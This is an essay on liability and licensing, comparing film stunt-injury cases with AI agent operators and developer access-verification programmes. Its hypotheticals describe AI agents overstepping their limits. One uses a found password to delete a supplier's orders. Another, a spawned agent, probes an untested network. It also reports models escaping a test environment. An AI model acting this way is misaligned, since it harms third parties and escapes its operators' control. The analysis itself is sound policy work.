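The director then wanted the camera to rise one second later, for a more exciting shot, and nobody told Jackson. Her British solicitors, Stewarts, say that she and the car were approaching each other at 115 km/h, so the gap between them shrank by nearly 32 metres in that second. The driver also started further back than he had in rehearsal. When he reached the point where he planned to give the order, Jackson was much too close. The camera hit her face and shoulder, and surgeons later amputated her left arm.

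Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care that the law requires. In *Jackson v Road Accident Fund* (2020), the High Court of South Africa found that the driver had been negligent and that Jackson had not. Stewarts describes this as a finding that the company operating the camera vehicle had planned and carried out the stunt negligently, but the judge's finding was about the driver.

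The judge rejected the defence's argument that a stunt rider accepts the risk of injury. Jackson had accepted the risk of mishaps that could happen even when everyone did their job, but she could not consent to a smaller safety margin she didn't know about.

The judgment brought her little money. The production's liability policy excluded injuries to cast and key crew, and neither the camera vehicle company nor the stunt coordinator's company had any insurance. Accident cover provided less than $1,000 for lost earnings and $33,000 for a lifetime of medical costs, according to Stewarts. Jackson sued the director, a producer and three companies in Los Angeles, alleging among other things that they had concealed the lack of cover. She later dropped the case, and the defendants' lawyers said there had been "no settlement or payment of any kind", The Press and Journal reported. Myburgh writes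 in *Lights, Camera, Devastation!* that her claim had to go ahead in South Africa because of jurisdiction.

The court there had ruled in 2019 that the collision was a road accident. Jackson's claim was therefore against the Road Accident Fund, a state body that compensates people hurt by negligent drivers, and the film companies dropped out of the litigation. The fund also indemnifies the people at fault, so the driver would not have to pay.

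In 2020 the judge made the Road Accident Fund liable for 100% of whatever damages Jackson could prove. The High Court of South Africa's *Road Accident Fund v Jackson and Others* (2024) records that the fund did not make an interim payment the court ordered in June 2023. In May 2024, on the day of a forced sale of some of its property to raise the money, the fund tried to appeal against the 2019 and 2020 rulings. The judge refused and ordered it to pay punitive costs.

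Jackson had claimed more than 40 million rand, but the trial to set the amount had not yet taken place by July 2024, according to Business Report's *RAF ducking and diving stuntwoman claim* (2024). No final award appears to have become public since. *Crash victims, families left destitute as RAF drags feet on payments* (Dube, 2026) reports that the fund recently admitted to a payment backlog of about 20 billion rand.

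Neither judgment mentions a stunt grade for Jackson, the coordinator or the driver. A grade might have meant a more careful driver, but after the accident Jackson needed a solvent defendant or a decent insurance policy.

### Joe Watts and *Fast and Furious 9*

On July 22, 2019, another performer threw stuntman Joe Watts over a balcony at a studio in Hertfordshire. The wire meant to hold him in mid-air came off his stunt vest, and he fell about 25 feet onto concrete, fracturing his skull and suffering a severe brain injury.

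Watts belonged to the British Stunt Register, according to his solicitors in Irwin Mitchell's *Stuntman Seriously Injured On Fast And Furious 9 Film Set*. The safety failings that investigators found were the production company's. They appear in the Health and Safety Executive's *Company fined as stunt performer sustains life-changing injuries during filming*:

- the risk assessment did not consider that a rope or link might fail;
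- nobody had to double-check that the link was tight, or look for stretching between takes;
- the link's manufacturer had ruled out its use as personal protective equipment;
- the harness had missed its six-monthly inspection;
- the crash mats did not cover the new landing area after changes to the set and the stunt.

The company, FF9 Pictures, pleaded guilty, and in November 2023 a judge fined it £800,000 and ordered it to pay £14,752.85 in costs. According to 2 Bedford Row's *Alex Stein in HSE prosecution*, the judge accepted that it was a "large" company for sentencing despite its falling turnover. CMS notes that such prosecutions had been rare, although about 160 non-fatal injuries occurred on British sets in the five years to February 2022.

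None of the fine went to Watts. He sued separately for about $1.2 million, according to We Got This Covered's *Producers for ‘Fast and the Furious’ admit negligence is the ‘sole cause’*. FF9 admitted that the only cause was its own negligence or that of people "for whom it is vicariously liable", as quoted in SlashFilm's *A Tragic On-Set Mishap Left A Fast And Furious Stunt Actor*. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for harm its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. FF9 left the amount for the court to assess or the two sides to agree, and no figure seems to be public.

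Unlike Jackson and the Berneckers, Watts could therefore sue a solvent company that admitted fault. In Britain, injured workers can sue for negligence whether they are employees or freelancers.

### An agent in another company's computers

The same rules would apply in a hypothetical AI case. A licensed operator employed by a furniture chain tells an agent to sort out disputed invoices, gives it the shared mailbox and unrestricted internet access, then goes into a meeting. The agent finds a supplier's password in an old email, logs in to the supplier's ordering system and deletes thousands of orders that it takes for duplicates. The supplier can't ship anything for nine days and loses $3 million. During testing, the agent's developer had seen its agents use passwords they happened to find, but it had neither fixed the problem nor warned customers.

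The supplier isn't anyone's employee, so the legal bar that defeated the Berneckers' claim would not apply. It also had not agreed to take part in anything dangerous.

Its claim against the operator would be for negligence. Leaving an agent alone with private messages and a way to act on outside systems looks careless. The main obstacle is that courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence, so the lawyers might argue about whether deleted orders count as damaged property. A licence would not make the operator any more able to pay $3 million, but it would make carelessness easier to prove, because the exam syllabus would show what the operator ought to have known. It could equally help a careful operator who had followed the accepted practice.

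The supplier would do better to sue the furniture chain. Under vicarious liability, the supplier needs to show only that the operator was careless at work, and the operator's licence gives the chain no defence. The licence would help the chain against a separate claim that it chose its staff carelessly, though it might still have been careless in supervising them.

If the operator were a freelancer, the chain might avoid vicarious liability, since clients generally aren't liable for an independent contractor's negligence. There are exceptions, particularly for unusually dangerous work. The Georgia judges looked at who controlled Bernecker's work and gave no weight to the contractor tax form Stalwart had issued him. A licence could help the chain avoid liability, because an operator who exercises independent professional judgement looks more like a contractor.

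The developer could face a negligence claim for ignoring a fault it knew about. It might also face strict product liability, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for injuries and damage to other property even if it took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove a defect, which in American courts means a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. For designs and warnings, courts often consider whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, so the claim can resemble one for negligence. An agent that asked before using a password nobody had given it would be an obvious alternative design.

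Licensing operators could weaken the claim against the developer. In most American states, a drug company can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. A developer might similarly argue that it need only warn licensed operators, who are trained to understand the danger. This argument would fail in the invented case because the developer warned nobody. But next time, it could list 200 known faults in a manual and blame any operator who overlooked one.

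The body that certified the operator would be the hardest to sue. In a 1995 British case, a surveyor had let a ship with a cracked hull continue its voyage after temporary repairs. The ship sank, and the cargo's owners sued the surveyor's employer, a classification society that certifies ships. The House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care. The supplier would be in a similar position to the cargo's owners, since it had never seen the operator's certificate and so could not have relied on it.

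A licence from a public board wouldn't necessarily help, because governments often have legal immunity for decisions to grant licences. A private register could, like SAG-AFTRA, decline to vouch for anyone's competence. The supplier would face a similar difficulty in suing an IVO that had approved the developer's model, and the FRONTIER Act would rule out any claim against the IVO for property damage. A certifier that deliberately passed candidates who had failed would be more likely to be held liable, but ordinary leniency probably wouldn't make it liable.

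### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update. Models already on the market generally stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software alone counted as a product.

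Under one provision directly relevant to licensing, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced if a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause the damage. A developer whose model was defective couldn't lower an injured person's claim by showing that a licensed operator had also been careless. It could only try to recover some of the money from the operator afterwards.

The supplier in the invented case couldn't claim under the directive, though. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. If the agent had erased a customer's family photographs, that customer might have a claim. The supplier's order book is business data, so the supplier would have to rely on national negligence law or a similar rule.

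The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people and companies harmed by AI to prove claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Whether European victims can recover business losses therefore still depends on which country's law applies.

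American liability law mostly comes from the states. California's general rule, as the California Legislature summarises it, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". *California AB 316* (2025) adds that a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule has applied since January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

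JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* connects California's law to cases such as Air Canada's, in which the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In the invented case, neither the furniture chain nor the developer could defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. The law still allows other defences, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and who else was at fault, so the developer could still blame the operator.

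The best-known American rulings concern other kinds of AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used a chatbot app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a company whose software screened job applicants could face discrimination claims as an agent of the employers that used it.

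Both rulings make it harder for an AI supplier to leave all the responsibility with its customers. Neither involved an agent damaging someone's computers, and a ruling that a chatbot app is a product wouldn't resolve the argument about financial losses.

### Whether a licence would protect the wrong people

Critics of operator licensing worry that it would move blame from rich developers to individuals who can't pay. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), shows how this could happen. According to PYMNTS, it would give some AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits, but only when licensed professionals used the product and the developer had published a model card and key design specifications.

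There is a reasonable argument for the bill. Its sponsor, Senator Cynthia Lummis, wants professionals to check an AI system's output and take responsibility for their advice, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). A doctor knows the patient, can reject the AI's suggestion, already has a duty to the patient and usually has malpractice insurance. An AI operator who had passed a short online exam might have neither the insurance nor enough information to spot the developer's mistake. If a similar law counted licensed operators as professionals, every new licence could widen the developer's immunity. RealistSec's Compact would protect developers more directly, through its safe harbour for those who check licences.

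AIP's page on the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill was introduced in June 2025. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

People already tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The driver took the criminal blame, but Uber was the one that paid, through a settlement with the victim's family.

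In the table below, a court splits a $3 million loss equally between the operator and the developer, and each owes only its own share. If the developer is immune, the operator owes the full $3 million. The operator has $50,000, and an employer could pay up to $2 million.

| Operator | Developer | Supplier receives | Supplier loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Liable | $3 million | Nothing |
| Employee | Immune | $2.05 million | $0.95 million |
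| Freelancer with $1 million of cover | Liable | $2.55 million | $0.45 million |
| Freelancer with $1 million of cover | Immune | $1.05 million | $1.95 million |
| Uninsured freelancer | Liable | $1.55 million | $1.45 million |
| Uninsured freelancer | Immune | $50,000 | $2.95 million |

Holding a licence doesn't by itself change any of these sums. It would matter if lawmakers used the licence as a reason to excuse the developer from liability, or required insurance to get one. The critics are therefore right about a licence that comes with developer immunity, but the immunity causes the harm, and a licensing law could leave it out.

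Supporters can also point out that most operators would be employees. The employer would normally pay the victim, and in California it must generally reimburse staff for losses they incur in doing their jobs. This argument is strong for a bank's employees but weak for freelancers, and licensing could increase the number of freelancers if companies found that hiring licensed contractors reduced their own liability. Lawmakers could prevent this by making the deployer liable for harm caused by anyone who operates an agent on its behalf, whatever the contract calls them. British safety law similarly lets employers hire an outside specialist to advise them but doesn't let them transfer their legal duties.

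Compulsory insurance helps the freelancer's victims up to the policy limit. It would also have helped Jackson if the policy covered the people most likely to be hurt. A law that required $1 million of cover but allowed insurers to exclude AI agents would leave the supplier no better protected.

Keeping the developer liable adds another source of money, and it would also give the developer a reason to stop its agents from using stray passwords, because it could have to pay $1.5 million for each such accident. Dividing the bill by fault already addresses much of developers' fair objection to paying for a customer's recklessness.

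The remaining problem is that some defendants can't pay their share. Lawmakers could let the victim collect the full amount from any defendant who was partly at fault, and let the defendants divide it among themselves. If the freelancer were uninsured, the developer would then pay $2.95 million instead of $1.5 million. That is hard on a developer that was only half to blame, but leaving the supplier with the loss would be harsher, since it was not to blame at all. The developer can also protect itself by asking for proof of insurance before it sells access to its more dangerous agents, much as Entertainment Partners asks for a certificate of insurance before it pays a film crew.

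## Whether unlicensed users can be kept out

A licence or insurance requirement for AI operators works only if somebody turns away anyone who ignores it. On a large film, several organisations can do that.

### Who can stop a film

Suppose an independent production with a budget of $22 million wants to film the balcony fall on a New York street. The city requires a permit for stunts, according to the payroll company Wrapbook. To get one, the producer must usually have at least $1 million of general liability cover per incident, under the Mayor's Office of Media and Entertainment's *Insurance Requirements for Film Permits and Premiere Permits*. The office accepts proof only from an insurance broker or agent, so the producer can't just claim to be insured. In Los Angeles, where FilmLA handles permits, a permit takes effect only once the producer has submitted satisfactory evidence of cover,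 under FilmLA's *Terms and Conditions* (2020). The minimum there is $1 million for most filming and $5 million if the production uses aircraft, according to the City of Los Angeles' *Insurance Requirements Film and Still Photography Permits* (2021).

The film's financiers can also refuse. They usually want a completion guarantee, a specialist company's promise that the film will be finished on schedule and within budget. The president of one such company, UniFi, told Schneidmiller (2024), in *Bond, Completion Bond*, that it may turn down 20% to 30% of the projects it considers, based partly on the team's experience. During filming, it can take over a troubled production and, in rare cases, fire the director. The entertainment lawyer Concoff (2018) writes in *Motion Picture Completion Guarantee Structure* that guarantors usually approve the producer, director and lead cast, and check that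 the insurance is adequate. Concoff doesn't list the stunt coordinator, but Media Services' *How to Bond a Film* lists a stunt breakdown among the documents a guarantor needs.

SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, forbids its members to work for a producer who hasn't signed a union contract, wherever the union has a national agreement for that kind of work (*What is Global Rule One?*). The penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion. Some members break the rule anyway. In the National Association of Voice Actors' survey *The State of Voiceover* (2026), 154 of 1,379 respondents were union members who admitted to unauthorised non-union work. Stunt performers would find it harder to hide such work, because they need a crew, whose members may talk about it, while a voice actor can record alone at home.

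Distributors have less influence over stunts. American distributors require insurance before they sign a deal, according to The Film Collaborative's *Distribution preparation for independent filmmakers*, but that insurance covers claims such as libel and copyright infringement, so a badly planned stunt would not affect it.

Suppose three friends use a phone to film one another jumping off a barn roof on a family farm. They use their own money, so they have no lender, and films with budgets below $5 million generally don't use a completion guarantee. None of them belongs to the union, and they post the video online themselves. Nobody is in a position to ask whether they have a stunt coordinator, even though their jump may be more dangerous than the professional one.

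New York left some of this gap on purpose. In 2007 the city proposed requiring a permit and $1 million of insurance even for many people filming casually in public, according to the civil liberties group NYCLU. Film-makers and photographers objected, NYCLU argued that the rules violated free speech, and the city withdrew them. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the later rules required permits and insurance for shoots with vehicles, sets, lights or similar equipment. People with a handheld camera or a tripod still need no permit unless they want exclusive use of city property, according to the Mayor's Office of Film, Theatre & Broadcasting's *OFTB Optional Permit*.

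### The developer's power to refuse

An AI developer usually has most of the power to refuse users. As long as the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, every request must go there, and the developer can block a single request or close the whole account. That is closer control than any insurer or union has over a film. But the developer's check may be the only one, whereas a film producer who fools the insurer may still fail to satisfy the completion guarantor. The developer also earns money from the customers it lets in.

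The leading developers already check who may use their models for risky work. Anyone with a paid plan can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but the model's safeguards pass many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who need looser safeguards, including those on Claude Mythos 5.2, must apply through a verification programme for cybersecurity or life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for the cybersecurity programme.

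OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from the company's own test of advanced hacking requests. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 2% of the requests under the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires the higher tier, Daybreak Red, complied with 95%.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a scheme that Google runs for organisations such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies. In October 2026, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a select group of Fairwind members first, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Cyber defenders also got Google's next model early, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

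The table compares the published conditions for cybersecurity work.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for the lowest tier, organisations for all three | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Identity check | Government ID, sometimes a live selfie; business registration for organisations | Government ID; company details for organisations | Background check on the organisation |
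| Evidence of suitability | Description of the work; more proof for higher tiers | Description of the work and a signed statement that it is accurate | Security history and record of ethical operations |
| Professional qualifications | Can count towards the middle tier | Not listed | Not listed |
| Liability insurance | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Withdrawal | At any time, if Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies | At OpenAI's sole discretion, without a refund | Not stated |

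Anthropic's middle tier comes closest to recognising an operator's certificate. It is for red teams, which attack a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A company's own red team can submit its members' security certifications, such as OSCP, or it can submit published research or a redacted test report instead. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have at least two certified testers, but the rest of its staff need no certificate. OSCP candidates have to break into practice machines, so the certification is good evidence that someone can hack but weaker evidence that they can supervise an AI agent doing it. None of the three developers lists training in supervising AI agents as a condition.

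The missing insurance is easier to fix. OpenAI's business terms require a customer that breaks the access rules to cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, without limit. A bank could pay such claims, but a two-person security firm probably couldn't. OpenAI could ask the firm for a certificate of insurance, as New York asks film producers, if an insurer were willing to cover the work.

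For biology, OpenAI accepts only organisations and asks more about how they supervise their staff. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer must name someone to oversee access and watch for misuse by insiders, and must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules make the employer responsible for its operators but do not require the operators to be tested.

Developers can withdraw access much faster than a guild could expel a member, but rejected applicants may have little protection. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes an applicant who asked support why the company had rejected them and was told that the process did not support "retries or appeals". One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, and even Toronto's voluntary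 stunt registry allows two appeals.

### Users whom these checks miss

Open-weight models are the biggest gap in a licensing scheme. The developer publishes the model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. After that, the developer can't see what people ask it or take the copies back. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest public ones. A law could still make it an offence to run one without a licence, and people who obey the law would get licences. Criminals would download the model anyway, and the authorities would have to find out that they were running it, which would be as difficult as it is with the friends on the farm.

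Shared accounts are a smaller problem, because developers can make sharing harder. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a physical security key or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A thief now needs more than a password, although an approved user could still lend someone the key. When Anthropic approves an organisation on a Team plan, the approval covers every user, so most of them may never have shown Anthropic any identification. A film insurer has an easier job, because the coordinator named on the form has to be there in person on the day of the stunt.

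Users in other countries would be outside a national licensing law, but a developer can check them wherever they live. In June 2026 Anthropic was extending early access to its first Mythos model to organisations in more than 15 countries, and required the organisations to pass security checks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India, adds 15 other countries* (2026). Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that OpenAI has screened new users against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. Customers that both companies refuse can still look for a developer in a country with looser rules.

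Unsupervised work is the hardest case for any operator's licence. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents. Suppose an approved tester tells an agent to check a client's network for weaknesses, then leaves it unsupervised. The agent creates 600 others, and one of them follows a connection into a supplier's network, which nobody has given permission to test. An identity check would find nothing wrong, because every request came from an approved account. The tester is officially the operator, but another agent wrote the instruction that led to the unauthorised access. If the tester has since left the firm and the agents are still running, there may be no operator.

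OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks of both misuse and misalignment, in which a model acts against its users' intentions. Checking customers would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to turn on an automatic review that can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it, even when no staff are present. The developer can also stop all 600 agents by closing one account, if it notices in time, but nobody can do this to agents running an open-weight model on private computers.

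### What partial control can achieve

Supporters of access checks reply that a delay can be valuable even if everyone eventually gets the technology. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to a small group of organisations. The aim was to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers had similar models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic released a public version with safeguards against hacking less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI delayed its Astra model after tests found critical hacking abilities, and days later offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

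The value of delaying attackers' access depends on how quickly defenders can fix weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 weaknesses in the kernel, or core program, of one popular operating system. Suppose there are exactly 400 and the maintainers can fix 100 a month. A six-month head start would let them fix all 400 and leave two months for people to install the updates. With a two-month head start, 200 would still be unfixed when attackers got a similar model. Access checks therefore help most when defenders have enough staff to make the repairs.

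Developers can also let people benefit from a restricted model without giving them access to it. Anthropic is working with security companies whose products run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested repair. The customer can't type instructions to Mythos, so a hospital could use such a product without employing a licensed operator. This works for defined jobs like repairing software, but it would be much less useful to a researcher who needs to ask questions nobody anticipated.

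Cloud companies could turn away some of the unlicensed users whom developers can't block. One powerful computer may be enough to run an open-weight model, but running a thousand agents at once would usually require renting computing power. A cloud company could ask for a licence before renting out that much, much like the identity checks proposed for compute providers. It would have little commercial reason to do so unless the law required every competitor to do the same.

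Insurers could put pressure on large firms by refusing to cover losses from powerful AI systems unless approved staff were running them. A bank, for example, would have a strong reason to agree. A criminal gang doesn't buy liability insurance, so this wouldn't prevent deliberate attacks, but it could prevent many careless accidents, such as the damage an unsupervised website agent might do. An operator's licence would probably also affect established companies much more than people who want to cause harm.

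### How to find out whether access checks work

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse, but says that with other safeguards they "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". It gives no figures for this reduction. The number of rejected applicants would not measure it, because many of them may be honest people with poor paperwork.

Independent testers could apply to the programmes undercover, some with genuine credentials and some with false ones. This would show how many impostors each developer approved and how many real defenders it turned away. Developers could also apply a new check to a random half of their customers first, then compare confirmed misuse in the two halves. OpenAI's security key requirement allows a rougher comparison of the number of stolen accounts before and after September 2026.

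The most important evidence would have to come from outside the developer, because attackers can switch models. Suppose attackers use a developer's model in 200 break-ins in the year before a new check and in 50 the year after. The developer could truthfully report a 75% fall. But if attackers switched to an open-weight model for 140 of the other 150 break-ins, the check prevented only ten, or 5% of the original 200.

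To measure whether unlicensed users are being kept out, the firms that investigate computer break-ins would have to record which model the attackers used, when they can tell, and share the totals with someone who doesn't sell AI. They would also need to record the damage, since an attacker who has to use an older open-weight model may still get in but steal less.
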